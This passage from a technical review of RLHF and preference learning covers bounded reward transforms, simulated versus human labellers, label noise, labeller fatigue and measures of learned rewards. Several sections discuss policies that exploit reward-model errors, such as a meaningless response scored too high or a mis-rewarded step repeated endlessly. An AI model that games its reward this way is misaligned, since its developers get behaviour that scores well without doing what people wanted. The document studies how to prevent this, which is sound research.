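| σ(r − r_ref) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

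On both curves, improving a response from 2 to 4 points above the reference adds much less reward than improving it from −2 to 0. The logarithmic version has no lower limit, so it penalises very bad responses more heavily.

The upper limit can make a large difference. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives a good response that scores 2 points above the reference, but once in a million times gives a meaningless one that the reward model wrongly scores 20 points above the reference. With β = 1 and the raw reward, the best policy gives the meaningless response 98.5% of the time, because its probability grows by a factor of e¹⁸, or about 66 million, relative to the good one. With Fu and colleagues' curve, the factor is only 1.13, and the policy still gives the meaningless response about once in a million times. The upper limit protects less when β is small, because the largest factor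 is e^(1/β).

Fu and colleagues tested their method on models with two and eight billion parameters. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was at least five percentage points higher than those of competing methods, and it still resisted over-optimisation after two full passes through the training data. Wang and colleagues reported substantial improvements over raw rewards when they trained models to be both helpful and harmless. Their logarithm helps here because it prevents a high score on one quality from making up for a very low score on the other. Raw scores of 4 and −4 have the same sum as 0 and 0, but after the scores are transformed, the sums are −4.04 and −1.39.

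Bounding the reward doesn't correct a wrong ranking. The meaningless response still has the highest reward, and a policy trained with a weak enough penalty will eventually learn to produce it. The curve also reduces the reward for responses that really are excellent.

### Which changes alter the goal?

Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring response to every prompt. Changing the reward doesn't affect that policy if the responses to each prompt stay in the same order, but it can affect the trade-offs in a policy trained in practice.

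| Change to the reward | Best policy without a KL penalty | Best policy with a KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One constant for all responses, or one for each prompt | Same | Same |
| One positive multiplier | Same | Changes as if β had been divided by it |
| Dividing by each prompt's deviation | Same if the network can do its best on every prompt at once | Changes as if each prompt had its own β |
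| A bounded, increasing curve for whole responses | Same if the network can do its best on every prompt at once | Moves less towards very high scores |
| Different statistics for each position, or a curve applied to each step after fitting | Can change | Can change |

The condition about the network matters because one set of weights has to handle every prompt. Suppose an update can raise the success rate on one question from 50% to 60%, or on another from 5% to 12%, but not both. The first option increases the average success rate more, because it gains 10 points on its question while the second gains 7. The second option increases GRPO's objective more, because 2 arcsin √p rises by 0.26 on its question and by only 0.20 on the first. A developer who wants the policy to improve on hard questions may prefer the second option, but should choose it deliberately rather than get it as a side effect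 of the normalisation formula.

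## Do findings from simulated labellers hold for people?

Much of the evidence on which pairs to ask about, how long clips should be and when to collect labels comes from programs that answer in place of people. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their method on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those included non-experts.

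A simulated labeller answers instantly and costs almost nothing, so experimenters can repeat a run ten times. It also needs a known reward function, which experimenters can use to measure how well the policy did. But Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that developers turn to RLHF when they have no such function. Human labellers can also get tired or misunderstand the task, which a program doesn't.

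Open-ended text has no true reward, so researchers usually use a large reward model as the labeller. Asghari and colleagues built theirs on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each pair of responses, it computes the Bradley–Terry probability that one is preferred to the other, then samples its choice using that probability. Its choices therefore follow the formula that most reward models assume, but people's choices may not.

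### B-Pref's six labellers

Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether methods that work with perfect answers also work with flawed ones. Their B-Pref benchmark has six simulated labellers, all built from one formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (W(A) − W(B)))

W is the clip's total true reward, with each step's reward multiplied by γ once for every step that follows it. A larger β makes the labeller more consistent, and a γ below 1 gives later steps more weight.

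- The perfect labeller always picks the clip with the higher total.
- The noisy labeller has a β of 1. It picks the worse clip 38% of the time when the totals differ by 0.5, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5.
- The mistaken labeller gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- The skipping labeller refuses to answer if both totals fall below a threshold, meaning that neither clip shows the desired behaviour.
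- The tying labeller calls a tie if the totals are close.
- The short-sighted labeller has a γ of 0.9. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a reimplementation of the 2017 method on two walking and two manipulation tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and tying labellers but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. Label smoothing, which trains the reward model towards targets less extreme than 0 and 1, did not help.

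The mistaken labeller is wrong more often than the one Christiano and colleagues allowed for in 2017. Their labeller answered at random 10% of the time, and half of those answers would be right by chance, so only about 5% of all its answers would be wrong.

On Quadruped, the skipping and tying labellers were both more useful than the perfect one. Skipping may help by removing comparisons in which both behaviours fail.

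B-Pref changes one aspect of its simulated labellers at a time, so none of them behaves like a realistic person. Researchers still use its error types, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to labels that mark single clips as good or bad.

### People compared with programs

In the 2017 robot experiments, 700 human labels were as effective as 350 to 700 simulated ones. On the Ant task, human labels did better than this, apparently because telling labellers to prefer clips of an upright robot guided learning better than the true reward's simple bonus for staying upright.

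On Atari, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human errors and disagreement between contractors working on the same run contributed to this gap, along with uneven labelling and the confusing clips in Qbert. They did not test these explanations separately.

They had also removed one source of disagreement in advance by dropping the penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, from the standard robot rewards, because a viewer can't see torque. A method tested with a simulated labeller that used the standard rewards would get information about torque that no person watching the clips could give.

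Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each policy learned from 1,000 labels, given in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000 of 500,000. The table shows the average return as a share of the return from a policy trained on the true reward.

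| Task | People, up to step 190,000 | Simulated, up to step 190,000 | People, afterwards | Simulated, afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Except early on, when human labels did better, human and simulated labels worked equally well until the last round, after which the policies trained on simulated labels did better. In the first round both labellers judged the same clips of nearly random movement, and after a short period of training the human labels had produced higher returns on all three tasks (0.87 against 0.69 for walking, for example). Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guide a clumsy robot well but struggle once all the clips look roughly right. Using only the pairs on which people agreed most did not meaningfully improve the policy.

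A majority vote of 50 labellers is more reliable than one labeller's answer, and it took about 100,000 answers per task, so an ordinary project would probably see a larger gap. However, the returns are calculated with the same reward function that the simulated labeller used, which favours the simulated labels. A person may consider two upright robots equally good at standing even though the reward function scores them differently.

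*Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives a clear example of people disagreeing with the reward formula. Five volunteers compared clips with the true total reward shown above each one to help with close calls. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. A policy that follows such labels will earn less true reward, even though it does what people asked for.

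Smaller studies mostly find modest differences. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies scored an average of 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones across seven datasets. Most of the drop came from one walking dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

In two small studies, the method that did better with simulated labels also did better with people. Before anyone answers a question, Muslimani and Taylor's method trains the reward model to give the lowest reward to stored examples of poor behaviour. It beat PEBBLE both with simulated labels and with 16 participants. Kharyal and colleagues' rating method also beat its rival both in simulation and when eight people rated clips, although participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Each study compared a new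 method with a single rival, on tasks that needed at most 100 labels per person.

People's answers also depend on things that most simulated labellers leave out. Simulated labellers usually judge by summed reward, but Knox and colleagues found that regret predicts human answers better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that taught participants to use one rule or the other. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, participants taught regret averaged 6.3 out of 7, while those taught summed reward averaged 4.2. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a single video about what the agent could do significantly shifted people's preferences.

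### Errors that depend on the clips

B-Pref's mistaken labeller is as likely to err on an obvious pair as on a confusing one. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulated labellers whose errors depend on what the clips show. Some erred more often when two clips were similar, and others when the clips differed greatly in torque. Another kind erred when the current reward model gave both clips nearly equal totals. Hybrid labellers combined two of these patterns.

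The main test used RIME, a 2024 method for learning from unreliable labels. It treats a label as suspect if it strongly contradicts the reward model's prediction, and may reverse it. This works well for random errors. If the model gives clip A a 95% chance of being preferred, a label wrongly favouring clip B has a loss of 3.0, while a correct label has a loss of 0.05, so the error is easy to detect. But if the model gives A a 52% chance, the losses are 0.73 and 0.65, which are too close for RIME to reliably tell wrong labels from right ones.

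The table shows RIME's final return on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, averaged over five runs.

| Where the errors fall | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere, at random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| On similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| On pairs the reward model scores as close | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| On pairs that are both similar and close | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

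When errors were common, those on close pairs did far more damage than random ones. This is a concern for active learning, because rules that pick uncertain pairs send labellers many close pairs. But the pattern varied between robots. On Walker, a two-legged robot, RIME did better with 30% errors on close pairs (498) than with 30% random errors (363), and returns varied widely between runs.

Li and colleagues also tested three methods with no defence against wrong labels. SURF, which uses the reward model's own predictions to label extra pairs, often did worst, probably because it multiplied the errors. RUNE, which rewards the agent for exploring where reward models disagree, was the most stable. RIME came first in 6% of the cases on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so RIME's defence clearly failed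 only on HalfCheetah.

Errors on similar clips can be almost harmless. In one test, a small vision-language model judged images of a pole balancing on a cart and got 45.8% of the labels wrong, which is close to guessing. The agent still learned, reaching a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when errors were random but equally frequent. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong label matters little. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm the errors will do.

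The experiments had no human participants, so they don't show which pattern people follow. For text, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent answers lean in particular directions, so they don't fully cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more answers from the same people would not correct this kind of bias.

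### Agreement, answer time and fatigue

Simulations often use an error rate of 10%. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work that found disagreement of around 25% between human labellers. The gap between simulated and human error is smaller than these figures suggest, because two people who each make independent errors 10% of the time disagree on 18% of pairs. If every pair has a right answer, 25% disagreement implies that each person has an error rate of about 15%, but where people want different things, some of the disagreement isn't error.

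Simulated labellers also leave out how long people take to answer. Response times can be informative because people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that adding them to the choices clearly improved reward learning on image comparisons. Response times are easy to record, but according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), standard preference datasets for language models don't include them.

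In 2023, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evidence from other labelling work suggests that fatigue matters. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches of text. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where two annotators produced more long runs. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), the quality of plain pairwise choices fell by 0.08 an hour, and by 0.03 for a format that also recorded hesitation. Each format had only five annotators, so the difference is tentative.

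Fatigue could be especially damaging in RLHF if the same people label throughout a run, because they are most tired at the end, when the policy is at its best and the clips are hardest to tell apart. A schedule that looks good with a simulated labeller, which doesn't tire, could therefore collect too many late labels when used with people.

### How to measure a learned reward

The simplest measure of a learned reward's quality is its accuracy on held-out labels. This doesn't require knowing the true reward, but errors in the labels limit the score. If 15% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model will score only 85%. Accuracies from two datasets therefore aren't comparable unless the labels are equally reliable and the pairs equally difficult.

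The choice of test pairs matters too. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), the test trajectories came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. They range from good to poor attempts at the task, but may include nothing like the strange behaviour of a policy that exploits a reward model.

When the true reward is known, experimenters can compare it with the learned one directly. EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this in three steps.

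1. Convert both rewards to a standard form that removes any potential shaping.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of steps.
3. Take the distance to be √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping, offset or positive scale, 0.5 for a correlation of 0.5, and 1 for exact opposites. It is quick to compute because it needs no policy training. But ignoring the offset is safe only if the agent can't change how long the task lasts. The distance also depends on which steps the experimenter chooses. Suppose there are 10,000 steps, the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward is correct except on one step with average true reward, where it is too high by 10. The distance is only 0.05, but an agent that can repeat that step will keep repeating it.

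Kharyal and colleagues use a related measure, the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares how two reward functions rank whole trajectories.

The third approach is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its true return. This tests what a developer usually cares about, but the result also depends on the training algorithm, and a policy can succeed for reasons unrelated to the reward. In the OPRIDE experiments, for instance, a policy trained on fixed recordings did nearly as well on a pushing task when every reward was zero.

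A more accurate reward model often doesn't produce a policy with higher return. Zhou and Biyik's reward models differed in accuracy but led to equally good policies, and training can still be slow with a perfectly accurate reward model if its reward variance is low.

Even two measures of return can give opposite results. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. On HalfCheetah, they varied the original policy's training from one to eight million steps, keeping the number of labels fixed. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new ones worse. Their explanation is that a well-trained policy produces mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward model learns little about the poor behaviour that every new policy starts with.

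The choice of measure can also affect whether a design feature seems worthwhile. In a small grid world with two rooms, McKinney and colleagues found that averaging five reward models hardly changed the original policy's return. The benefit appeared when they trained new policies. Those trained on a single reward model often did much worse than the original policy, while those trained on the average of five always did at least as well as the original.

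| Measure | Needs a true reward? | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on held-out labels | No | Behaviour absent from the test pairs |
| EPIC distance | Yes | Rare errors that a policy can exploit |
| Return of the policy trained alongside the reward | Yes | Whether the reward can train another policy |
| Return of a new policy trained from scratch | Yes | Faults that only a different algorithm or environment would expose |

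Papers also report returns on different scales. Suppose random behaviour earns 200, a policy trained on the true reward earns 1,000 and the policy being tested earns 600. B-Pref divides by the true-reward result, which gives 0.60. On a scale that sets random behaviour to 0 and the true-reward result to 1, the same policy scores 0.50. Metcalf and colleagues also average over all of training. On the standing task, this gives 0.60 for people's labels and 0.82 for simulated ones. After the last labels, the figures were 0.61 and 0.96, so a paper that reported only late performance would show a gap of 0.35 instead of 0.22.

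Methods given the same number of queries may also take up different amounts of a person's time. Kharyal and colleagues count one rating and one comparison as the same amount of feedback, although a comparison requires a person to watch twice as many clips. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the number of queries by the measured average time per query. Comparisons took longer than the simpler labels, but 20 minutes of comparisons still produced considerably better policies than 20 minutes of simpler labels.
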